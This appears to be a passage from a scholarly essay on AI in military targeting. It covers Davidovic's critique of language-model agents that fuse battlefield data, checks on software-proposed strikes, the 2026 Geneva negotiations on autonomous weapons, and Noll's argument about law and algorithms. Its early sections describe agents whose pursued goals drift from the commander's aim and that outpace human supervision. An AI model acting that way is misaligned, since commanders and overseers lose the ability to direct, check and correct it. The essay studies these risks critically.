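There is much less public evidence about how American forces used language models in the 2026 war on Iran. Davidovic (2026) writes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that the war and a March dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic revealed how widely the US military uses these models, but she does not identify a strike in which a model proposed the target.

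Some of the press reports she cites concern a strike on a school in Iran. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault. NBC News reported that Democrats had asked the Pentagon about the role of AI, and a website called Awesome Agents claimed that AI had probably caused the bombing, which it said killed 175 people. Neither the finding of fault nor the Democrats' question establishes that AI caused the strike. An out-of-date entry in a target list could cause such a strike without any AI, and a language model could pass on the same entry without anyone noticing. To attribute the strike to a model, investigators would need to know what the model contributed and what the approving officer saw.

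The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for technology that would let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

### Agents that interpret the evidence first

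An agent of this kind combines a language model with a memory and tools such as databases and sensors. The model breaks an instruction into steps, uses the tools, examines the results and continues until it treats the task as finished. Davidovic, a philosopher, is mainly concerned with agents that fuse data, combining many sources into one picture of the battlefield. In one of her examples, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches the sensor data, finds that three cameras recorded a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and reports a probable answer.

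She argues that four features make such agents useful and also weaken human judgement:

- Initiative: the agent decides when to gather more data and when to consult a person. Older systems consult someone at points that engineers fixed in advance.
- Interpretation: it reconciles conflicting reports and works out what its instructions mean, in ways that users may be unable to trace.
- Goal-orientedness: it turns a commander's aim into smaller goals and changes their order as events unfold, so the aim it pursues may drift from the one the commander had in mind.
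- Dynamic memory: it draws on earlier observations, so it may treat two situations differently even though they look the same to the operator.

Davidovic then proposes a minimum test, that a person's judgement must form part of the explanation and justification of what happened. The reason a strike hit one truck and not another lies largely in how a person or a software agent combined the data. When a software agent did so, she argues, the human contribution is too slight to count as the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" that states discuss in Geneva.

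She considers the objection that people may exercise enough judgement when they develop and test the agent. She replies that an agent which keeps revising its plan can end up so far from what anyone intended that their intention no longer explains the result. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent in real time. She replies that it would process too much for them to follow, so they would need another AI system, which would itself do some interpreting.

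The last objection is that an officer still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld a video that proved his alibi. The missing video explains the wrongful charge more than the prosecutor's decision does.

The comparison is a good warning, but it does not support a conclusion specific to machines. A police officer withheld the video, and the prosecutor did exercise judgement, but on bad evidence. The comparison supports a rule that whoever decides must be able to find out what the summary left out. A software agent could make that easier, for instance by keeping a complete record of the reports it discarded, though somebody would need time to read it.

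Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to fuse data in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot be effective, and to develop new ways of testing agents, including in teams with people. She also proposes stronger oversight, with some controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Those limits would depend on whether the purpose is safety, responsibility, dignity or institutional stability.

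Her argument is partly a forecast. She illustrates the task with Lattice, a battle-management product from the American company Anduril, but accepts that no public evidence shows Lattice has a language-model agent at its core.

### Commanders have always relied on others

Commanders have never checked most of what they are told. A general in 1944 could not re-examine every aerial photograph or question every informant, yet nobody denies that he made decisions. If relying on analysts is compatible with judgement, relying on software might be too.

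B. made a version of this argument when he said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People do distort intelligence out of grief, ambition and fear, and a commander who knows that a program makes fewer mistakes has a good reason to prefer it.

But commanders could ask a staff analyst how she knew something, and she could raise doubts that nobody had asked about. Two former senior Israeli officers told the Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had weakened a "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could take concerns to top commanders. The newspaper also found that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. A commander needs to know the source of a finding to judge how much weight to give it.

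Software can also repeat a mistake on a much larger scale. If one analyst wrongly treats police officers as fighters, a colleague may disagree, but a program that makes the same error can mark every police officer in a city within a day. The earlier point that nobody with a legal duty has classified the target applies here only if the approving officer leaves the classification to the software.

Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law, argues in a 2024 article in *Global Society* that human agency in proportionality assessments lies in the legal reasoning of commanders and their teams. She considers software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate unfit for that purpose, because it produces its answer in a substantially different way. This is a strong reason not to adopt the recommendation as the decision, but a commander might still use it as a second opinion. Woodcock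 also warns that software that only supplies intelligence can shape the commander's reasoning, since machine learning can be unreliable, biased and opaque. This warning is harder to answer. The Israeli model's estimate of who was at home, for example, could determine whether a strike fell within the allowance, even though the model did not assess proportionality.

### When approval is a judgement

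Approval is a judgement only if the approver could discover that the proposal is wrong and act on that. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target supports this view. Even Jensen, who thinks a machine may do the analysis, has no reason to give weight to a human check that could not find an error.

The time needed to check a proposed target depends on what might be wrong with it. Twenty seconds may be enough to see on live video that a supposed tank is a tractor, but not to find out whether a phone has changed hands. Israeli officers sometimes traced the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. A captain facing a missile does not have that long, but an army can often wait an hour before bombing a low-ranking fighter asleep at home.

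The officer also needs to see the grounds for the proposal, and preferably some evidence that the software did not use. The Washington Post reported that at the start of the war the military reduced the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some soldiers attacked without any. More pieces help only if they are independent. If a phone now belongs to someone else, a second report that relies on the same number will repeat the mistake.

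Understanding a system's error rate requires knowing which cases it gets wrong, and at what threshold. An officer who knows that mistakes usually involve borrowed phones can look for signs that a phone has been borrowed. An officer who knows only the overall figure of 10 per cent does not know what to look for, and that figure stops being reliable when someone lowers the threshold. A further danger, suggested by the experiments on automation bias, is that people tend to follow a system more readily when they believe it is well tested.

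Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. Several Israeli officers told the New York Times that superiors encouraged them to propose a set number of targets each day, and B. described being shouted at for more. An officer under that pressure may have the authority to reject a target but good reason not to. Records can help to show whether officers are refusing targets when they should. If a system is known to mark 100 people wrongly in every 1,000, and a unit approves all 1,000, its review has prevented none of those errors. A high rate of refusal proves less, because officers may be rejecting correct proposals. Inspectors would have to examine a sample of both approvals and refusals to find out whether officers were catching the mistakes.

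## What states have said and agreed

Governments could settle by treaty how much a person must decide before a weapon strikes. They have discussed this in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 they agreed on a text that calls for control and human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. They did not agree on whether the law already requires this.

### The convention and its consensus rule

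The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which to accept. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The Convention has 128 member states, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

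The Group of Governmental Experts, which has met on these weapons since 2017, decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block a text. The agreed wording therefore carries some weight, because the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India all let it pass. But any of them can also demand weaker wording in return for not blocking a text. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, which presents the views of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, accuses a small group of states of abusing the consensus rule in this way.

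In 2023 the member states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out this mandate at the group's last session, as recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN does not check these transcripts, so individual words may be wrong. An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a declaration without legal force, so the mandate let states work on the content while postponing their main disagreement, which was whether it should be binding.

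### From "essential" to "needed"

In 2019 the group concluded that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It did not specify whose judgement, about what, or when. Many states wanted to require "meaningful human control". Belgium reminded the group in 2026 that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for those states.

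The fullest version of that compromise is in the chair's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the group's name for the weapons.) Under this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The adjective lets the human role vary, so a ship's crew under missile attack need not do everything that an army searching a town must do. States should ensure this role through measures such as these:

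- A person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- The people responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly modify its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables itself.
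- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The first measure comes close to the assessment claim, that a person must make the legal assessment of an attack. But the draft introduces the list with "should", which drafters normally use for recommendations.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had also moved the phrase from the section on existing obligations under IHL to a section on obligations specific to LAWS. A government that denies any present duty could cite the move as evidence that the duty would be new, but the evidence is weak because the second section also repeats rules that nobody considers new, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

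The main sentence kept changing during 2026:

| Text | Human role |
|---|---|
| 2019 report | Human judgement is essential to ensure compliance with international law |
| December 2025 draft | Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure compliance |
| July 2026 draft | Human judgement and control are needed, but this does not necessarily mean constant direct control |
| Chair's suggestion at the last session | Control and human judgement are needed; people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine that the use will comply with IHL |
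| Report adopted in September 2026, as the chair summarised it | Control and human judgement are required to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict |

### Which word comes first

According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel preferred the phrase "control and human judgement", in which only the judgement has to be human, to "human judgement and control". It thought the latter invited readers to infer that people must go on controlling the weapon while it operates. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and activation. The United Kingdom agreed that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require, and said it was critical to keep human judgement in implementing the law.

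Pakistan objected that the word "control" on its own suggests a machine could control itself, when only people set the area, duration and target profile. It also wanted judgement to come before control, because people must judge what the law requires before they use control to achieve it. Sri Lanka feared that the new order, with control first, would reduce people to administrators of a system, which would make it hard to prove what a commander knew and intended. China preferred the old order for a different reason: it regards judgement as part of human control.

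The adopted report kept the new order. The change makes little difference for a drone that shuts down at the edge of a fixed area, because somebody had to choose the area. It could matter more for a weapon that adjusts its own limits, because a government might describe that adjustment as control.

### Whether one decision in advance is enough

Some states found the chair's proviso, that people must "determine" that the use of a weapon will comply with IHL, too strict, and others found it too weak. Israel said it might require a human determination for each use, which IHL does not require. It wanted the text to specify the lawful outcome and leave the decision-making process open, which is close to Jensen's view. Norway objected that the proviso seemed to treat a determination before activation as sufficient in every case, although the duty of constant care can require people to reassess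 an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan added that a state could decide in good faith that a weapon would comply and then have no means of restraining the weapon.

Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which its user cannot abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's software might still be able to.

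Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant supervision. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. On this reading, the captain of a ship under missile attack would comply, because the law does not require reconsideration when it is not feasible. An army that sent a munition to search a road for six hours, with no way of contacting it, would find it much harder to comply.

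The United States proposed its own wording on measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. It also listed three measures it considers always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How thoroughly an army carried out these measures would depend on what was feasible, but it could not omit them. This is a substantial commitment from a government that, as Reuters reports, sought flexibility on human judgement.

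But the American delegate added that the assessment was "not one of legal obligation", and the proposed wording does not specify that a person must make it. A computer's estimate of civilian deaths might therefore qualify. Similarly, the US Law of War Manual allows weapons to make factual determinations but not legal ones.

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said in the same debate that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It described this as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard.

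### What states removed

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft. He had deleted a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Some supporters of strict rules had also criticised the paragraph, because the December version let states keep some prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that observers had called this a loophole.

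The next evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. Delegations finished early on Saturday 5 September, but the official adoption date is 4 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not attribute individual cuts to either.

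In the debates earlier that week, Israel had asked to delete the clause that mentioned ethical considerations. By Thursday the draft no longer included explainability, which Chile complained about in a session that the United Nations also transcribed, but it still required weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. States must therefore have dropped those three terms between Thursday and the adoption. Austria later protested that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

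When the chair presented the report a week later, he said the adopted text does require that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript of a preparatory meeting). This requirement serves much of the deleted terms' purpose for foresight, because a planner who understands what a weapon will do can estimate the harm. But it is harder to check because, although testers can measure how often a weapon behaves as predicted, a government can claim to understand one without producing any figures.

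The two accounts of the report differ on its legal scope. Human Rights Watch says that states narrowed it from all international law to IHL alone. The chair's summary gives the scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is wider than IHL. The United States had proposed almost the same wording, which Norway thought would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. Israel had asked for IHL alone, so if the chair's summary is exact, Israel did not get that limit.

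States also agreed on a working description of the weapons, which determines when the call for control and human judgement applies. In August the ICRC had urged them not to narrow the draft's description, and had asked for any future treaty to include its proposed limits on targets. The adopted description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained how he understood one of the description's exceptions. He said that a system that chooses objects within a category of targets is covered, but that a "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning the attack have identified that group themselves, for example as a particular formation.

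A munition sent to find any tank in a valley would thus be a LAWS, but one sent against four tanks that an officer has already identified apparently would not. The distinction is sensible if the group is small and the officer has recent information about it, but an army might be tempted to stretch it by treating every enemy vehicle in a district as one formation.

### How far governments accept a duty

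The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many of the weapons before development and again before fielding, though some supervised defensive systems are exempt. People who use the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

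The directive is more specific about procedure than anything the Geneva group has adopted, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking any other government. Reuters reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could bring benefits under IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Each state would then be the main judge of whether its own control was adequate.

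Several governments accept a human role but deny that it is a legal duty in itself. Israel called judgement and control "possible means of supporting compliance" with IHL and said they were not a standalone rule. Australia took the same view. Just before the adoption, Türkiye said references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript.

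The United Kingdom also wants the work to remain within the CCW, but it connects judgement more closely to the law. It told the group that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, which armed forces carry out through measures of control. Denmark's view falls between the British and Israeli ones. It said that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that using an autonomous weapon in compliance with its existing rules always requires some human involvement.

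China called human control a core element, but in the same United Nations debate it resisted a list of limits that would put that control into practice by restricting the scale, duration and area of an operation. It argued that different battlefields require different measures. By 3 September, India thought the paragraphs on the human role were in good shape, but it wanted the group to choose modal verbs carefully so that they did not prejudge the nature of the instrument (repeated use of "must", for example, would make the text read like a treaty).

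Support for negotiating binding rules has grown quickly. At a session in September 2025 (described in Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, 2025), a group of 42 states declared itself ready to negotiate. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states, including 70 members of the Convention, or 55 per cent of its membership. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Brazil accepted the draft of 3 September as a possible compromise but warned that any further dilution would be untenable. Both nevertheless let the weaker final text pass.

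### What is at stake in law

If IHL already requires human judgement, a treaty would clarify an existing duty. Otherwise, it would create a new one that bound only the states that joined. The answer also affects the legality of past attacks. A commander who left the assessment to well-tested software in 2025 and harmed no civilians may have broken the law if IHL already required human judgement, but probably did not otherwise.

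Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons make it easier, by pressing for a new rule, for opponents to argue that existing law does not contain one. If the negotiations fail, opponents can add that states considered the rule and rejected it. The argument is not conclusive, because states often write down duties that already bind them, as they did in 1977 with the ban on attacking civilians. The ICRC tries to avoid the problem by treating control over a weapon's effects as a requirement of existing law and the treaty as guidance on how to meet it.

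The wording adopted in September leaves open whether the law itself requires human judgement. Suppose a factory's safety policy includes the sentence "supervision is needed to ensure compliance with the fire regulations". An inspector may conclude that the regulations require supervision. The manager may reply that they require only the prevention of fires, and that supervision is the usual way to achieve it. Similarly, Austria can read the report as recognising a legal requirement of human judgement, and Israel can read it as describing a means of compliance.

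Taken literally, "needed" is hard to reconcile with Israel's reading, because if nobody can comply with the law without human judgement, anyone who must comply must also exercise that judgement. One answer is that people are needed only until machines can ensure compliance without them, in which case the text supports only the competence claim. The other is that people can exercise that judgement beforehand, through design and planning. To support the assessment claim, the requirement would have to be lasting and apply to the particular attack, and the states did not agree on either point.

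The consensus could still have had legal effects that some governments did not want, because courts may interpret a treaty in the light of later agreements between its parties and identify customary law partly from what states declare to be law. To guard against this, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, put on record that "must" in the report refers only to duties a state already has, and that accepting the wording did not mean recognising it as settled customary law. Anyone who cites the report as proof of a universal duty will have to address that statement.

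### The decisions of October and November 2026

The group sent its report to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, recommending that member states endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject in October, before the conference met. According to the ICRC, quoted by A News, 163 states used the resolution to call for negotiating an instrument. The committee decides by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states and it cannot start negotiations within the CCW.

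The Review Conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

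The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements for one. But the group still decides by consensus, so the 70 members that want binding rules cannot outvote the governments that prefer national guidelines. If those governments accept only a declaration, it could repeat that control and human judgement are needed but leave each state to decide what that means. A binding protocol could be just as vague, but a government that joined it would find it harder to describe human judgement as optional.

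## Whether the rules keep their meaning when machines apply them

In "War by Algorithm: The End of Law?", a chapter in the 2019 book *War and Algorithm*, the international lawyer Gregor Noll concludes that "it is not possible to subject algorithmic forms of warfare to the law". Governments in Geneva all assume that it is possible, though they disagree about how the law should govern autonomous weapons. Noll thinks that following a law takes a conscious mind, so even a faultless weapon would only behave as if it followed one. His argument extends the meaning claim from terms such as "excessive" to the whole of the law.

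### Noll's argument

Noll calls law "excarnate" (out of the flesh) when it exists as written words outside any person, as in a statute or treaty. It becomes "incarnate" (embodied) when someone studies the text, works out what it requires and complies. In *Law's Ends*, a response to Noll in the same book, the legal scholar Sara Kendall (2019) explains that he takes this model from religions with one God and a written law. He thinks modern legal codes, including the treaties on war, work in the same way. In his view, the law of war is "a kind of call" to use weapons responsibly, and only someone who can understand a call can answer it or deserve blame for ignoring it.

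Computer code is also excarnate, but it takes effect when a machine executes it, without anyone taking it up in this way. On this view, even a weapon that never strikes a civilian is not obeying the rule of distinction, just as a fence that keeps people out is not obeying the law of trespass.

In *On the Future Perfect of Artificial Intelligence and War*, a review of the book, Gordon (2021) draws a related contrast between study and training. People study a law and argue about it. Engineers train a neural network, which is software that learns from examples, and after that it simply executes. A lawyer who rereads Article 51 may conclude that armies have misapplied it for years, but a network that has learned only from those armies' decisions cannot reassess them in the same way.

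Kendall adds that there is no rule for the application of rules, a point philosophers have made since Kant. Suppose an army issues a manual that defines "excessive" as "clearly out of proportion to the gain". Its officers must then judge what is clearly out of proportion. A second manual could define that, but the officers would have to apply the second definition too. Eventually somebody has to judge whether a case falls under a rule without another rule to decide it.

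Noll also offers a paradox, which Kendall quotes: an autonomous weapon subject to outside law "would no longer be an autonomous weapons system at all". This confuses two meanings of "autonomous". Philosophers call people autonomous if they live by laws they give themselves, whereas engineers call a gun autonomous if it can fire without further human intervention. If a captain limits the directions in which the gun may fire, it is still autonomous in the engineers' sense. The rest of Noll's argument does not depend on the paradox.

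### A law that no program could contain

Ioannis Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, shares much of Noll's view of machines but draws a different conclusion about law. He argues that military technology has long served to raise its users above their enemies and above themselves. They place themselves above the enemy by keeping physically distant and believing they belong to a higher civilisation. They also try to rise above human weakness, which they blame for atrocities, in the hope that something more rational will do better. Kalpouzos thinks both ambitions lead armies to mechanise judgement, and that lawyers contribute whenever they treat law as logic that an algorithm could run.

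He doubts that law can play a meaningful part either by checking new weapons against existing rules or by banning "killer robots". Instead, he wants lawyers to work towards a law of war that nobody could reduce to code, because applying it would require emotion, imagination and the judgement of someone in the situation.

Noll thinks that machines cannot apply the law even as it stands. Kalpouzos instead proposes how lawyers should understand the law, which implies that many now understand it differently. His proposal therefore gives little reason to think that a commander who relies on software today is breaking the law. Emotion also does not always make people more humane, so a law that gave it a larger role would need a way to allow for pity but not revenge.

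### Testing the argument

Noll's case can be restated as follows:

1. To obey a legal rule, one must take it as a demand and judge what it requires.
2. No further rule can replace that judgement.
3. Only a conscious being can take up a demand and judge in this way.
4. The software in a weapon is not conscious.
5. Therefore, when software selects a target, nobody has applied the law to the strike.

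The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offers some support for the idea that obeying a rule takes more than acting in line with it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined an outside observer who notices that drivers usually stop at red lights and predicts that the next driver will too. Drivers who take what Hart called the internal point of view treat the red light as a reason to stop, and criticise those who don't. Similarly, observing that a weapon never fires at ambulances does not establish that it treats the red cross as a reason to hold fire.

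But Hart did not think everyone in a legal system had to take the internal point of view. Officials had to accept the rules for identifying and applying the law, while ordinary citizens could obey out of fear or habit. He thought a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be deplorably sheeplike, but he saw little reason to deny that it had a legal system. Similarly, a gunner who spares a hospital only because he fears a court martial has still complied with the law.

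A commander who decides whether expected harm is excessive is more like an official. The law leaves that decision to the attacker, and a court can review it only afterwards, if at all. Hart's account therefore suggests that somebody responsible for an attack should accept the proportionality rule as a reason to hold back, but not that the person or machine that fires the weapon must do so.

No rule governs the application of rules, but this is as true of people as of machines. Training gives a soldier the ability to recognise a tank without consulting a definition, and a neural network also classifies tanks without consulting another rule. A more plausible difference is that the soldier can give reasons and reconsider them. But language models can produce legal reasons too, and in the refusal experiments some of them explained which rule a request would break. Noll's defenders can reply that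 producing an explanation is not the same as understanding it. That reply relies on the premise about consciousness, and the point about rules adds nothing to it.

The question also matters less for some rules than for others. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that IHL mostly follows a "machine logic", sorting people and objects into one of two categories, such as combatant or civilian, usually by what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform, for example, is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. Heller thinks frightened soldiers can comply because the rules are this simple. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as when two boys are playing with toy guns. His description fits the rule of distinction much better than the rule of proportionality, since nobody can see whether harm is excessive.

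In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) identifies three difficulties in following abstract rules: the rules differ in kind, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them requires what he calls global reasoning. Better machines could in principle overcome these difficulties, so the difficulties support the competence claim more directly than the meaning claim.

Few people would dispute that a loitering munition lacks consciousness, but the claim that only a conscious being can follow a rule is more doubtful. Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini, whom Kalpouzos quotes, hold that a system needs purposes to be fully guided by norms. Such a system has a model of the facts, a set of goals and a plan it has committed to, which engineers call its "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions". A norm can affect which plan the system chooses.

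Noll could object that these are only labels for stored data, but he would then have to explain what consciousness adds to representing a rule and acting on it. His model of incarnate law describes how people in one tradition have followed laws. Kendall points out that this tradition is Western and that the model seems to leave out pre-colonial legal orders. Laws may have been followed consciously only because, until recently, only people could apply them.

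Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that the software did not apply the law, but the person who activated the weapon may have applied it. Heller argues this on the grounds that people determine what kinds of target the machine will strike. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know differs from deciding in the moment to kill. Heller compares using such a system to reconnaissance by fire, in which troops shoot into an area without knowing whom they may hit. Schwarz and Renic respond that those troops still understand what it means to kill a person.

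An officer who activates an autonomous weapon presumably understands that too. Like the dignity argument, this objection grows stronger the longer and more widely the weapon searches, because the officer then knows less about each strike.

Gordon reports that Noll rejects a simple choice between human and machine, because their properties combine so thoroughly in modern weapons that nobody can isolate them. This helps explain why it is hard to say who made the decision when an officer approves a target that software proposed. But it also weakens Noll's conclusion, because if the human contribution cannot be separated from the machine's, nobody can be sure that the law played no part in the result.

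### Whether good results are enough

Heller asks what moral objection would remain if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. By his standard, an army may use such a weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can prove that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would there. He expects autonomous weapons to meet this standard in the near future for some fighting in the air and at sea, but perhaps never for close combat in cities. He emphasises that evidence could prove him wrong, whereas he thinks no evidence could refute his critics' belief in human superiority.

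Like Jensen, Heller can appeal to the purpose of IHL. *Programmed to Obey* describes IHL as pragmatic because it is meant to reduce suffering after the rules against starting wars have failed. The law applies equally to an aggressor and to the country defending itself, regardless of who deserves to win.

Noll doubts that anyone can test such a promise. According to Gordon, Noll argues that armies would need a parallel history to test AI warfare, since they cannot fight the same war twice and compare the outcomes. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts about whole wars, but a weaker objection to narrower comparisons, such as how often a weapon and a group of soldiers each mistake a tractor for a tank in similar trials.

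Heller's standard is harder to apply to proportionality, because a tally of deaths does not show which attacks were excessive. Even if a machine can decide on strikes without human understanding, as Heller's reply allows, people who understand the rule still have to judge the results.

In his original article, Heller (2023) also accuses critics of comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no anger or fear. Decades of psychological research suggest that real soldiers are nothing like this. Schwarz and Renic reply that their objection does not depend on people being good. They say that the people who made the law of war knew their own flaws and made it for flawed people, and that Heller treats war as if it were an engineering problem.

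His charge damages the competence claim much more than the meaning claim. Noll needs soldiers to be capable of understanding the law, not to act on that understanding every time. But if he also holds that a strike falls outside the law whenever nobody has thought about it, then so does much ordinary warfare, including every shot that a panicking soldier fires. It would be better to require only the capacity for thought. A court can blame a soldier for failing to think because he could have done so, whereas blaming a munition would be pointless. Kalpouzos similarly argues that criminal liability makes no sense unless the law assumes that a soldier's sense of humanity survives in war, though he is prepared to call that assumption a fiction.

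### Whether the law was ever humanitarian

Kendall doubts an assumption behind the argument so far, which is that the rules have humanitarian content that could be lost. She agrees with Noll about machines and law, but asks whom this law has protected. European powers began to write the modern law of war in the nineteenth century, largely to restrain violence among themselves. Around the same time, they were making treaties about their colonies, for example at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. Between the world wars, she writes, the term "civilians" mainly referred to people caught up in European conflicts and excluded non-combatants under colonial rule. The proportionality rule also explicitly permits some civilian deaths for the sake of a military gain.

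Kendall expects powerful states to benefit from autonomous weapons and to use them on the territory of weaker ones. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses software to pick out objects in drone footage, was reportedly supporting intelligence operations in Africa and the Middle East by December 2017. She therefore puts more hope in political refusal than in new law. Her example is Google, which decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees petitioned against it.

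Her historical account does not settle what the rules mean now. Many former colonies took part in the conference that adopted Additional Protocol I, and the Protocol expressly covers peoples fighting colonial domination. Its definition of a civilian does not depend on race or nationality. Her point about enforcement is harder to answer, because a rule that courts apply mostly to the weak protects fewer people than its wording suggests. A machine would not correct this. If it applied the rules exactly as a powerful army understood them, it would reproduce that army's permissions along with its restraints. But even an unevenly applied rule protects some people, so losing it would still do harm.

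### Keeping the form without the content

A rule's legal form is its words, procedures and outputs, and its normative content is the reasons and values behind it. The reason behind proportionality is that civilian lives matter, so an attacker needs a good enough justification for endangering them. An army can keep using the word "proportionate" when that reason no longer influences its decisions.

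The proportionality rule loses its meaning when an army fixes one number of civilian deaths and calls every attack below it proportionate. Israeli officers reportedly had allowances of this kind in Gaza. In a note, Kendall quotes the writer Eyal Weizman's description of an earlier exercise, in which Israeli experts in law and military ethics each wrote down how many civilian deaths they would accept as legitimate. The answers averaged 3.14. The experts may have had a particular kind of target in mind. But a commander who applied their average to every target would no longer be weighing civilian deaths against military gain, so an attack expected to kill three civilians for no real gain would count as proportionate.

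In that case, people caused the loss of content by choosing the numbers and averaging them, which they could have done by hand. A machine can make the loss worse by applying the number thousands of times without anyone having to look at it again. But not every fixed number has this defect. Schmitt and Thurnher's separate limits for each type of target can preserve the content if someone has weighed each limit against the target's value.

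A person can also complete a checklist without thinking. Schwarz and Renic describe operators who approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept'". The operator is conscious and may have studied the law, and the record will show a human approval for every strike, so everything that Noll's argument requires is available but unused.

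How much is lost depends on what the operator has to check. An operator can check for a red cross on a roof without reflecting on why the law protects hospitals, and the patients are just as safe. But ticking a box marked "harm not excessive" achieves nothing unless the operator has weighed the harm. The software contributes to this problem by producing targets faster than people can consider them, and so do the commanders who set the pace. The same thing could happen without software if clerks approved targets without considering them.

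If a program's verdicts matched those of good commanders, it would not allow three deaths for nothing, and its verdicts would depend on the value of each target as theirs do. The rule would protect people near the target as well as it did before. Noll would say that the program still did not obey the law, and he may be right, but it is hard to see what those people would have lost. The program's verdicts would still reflect the reasons behind the rule, because they would follow those of commanders who acted on those reasons.

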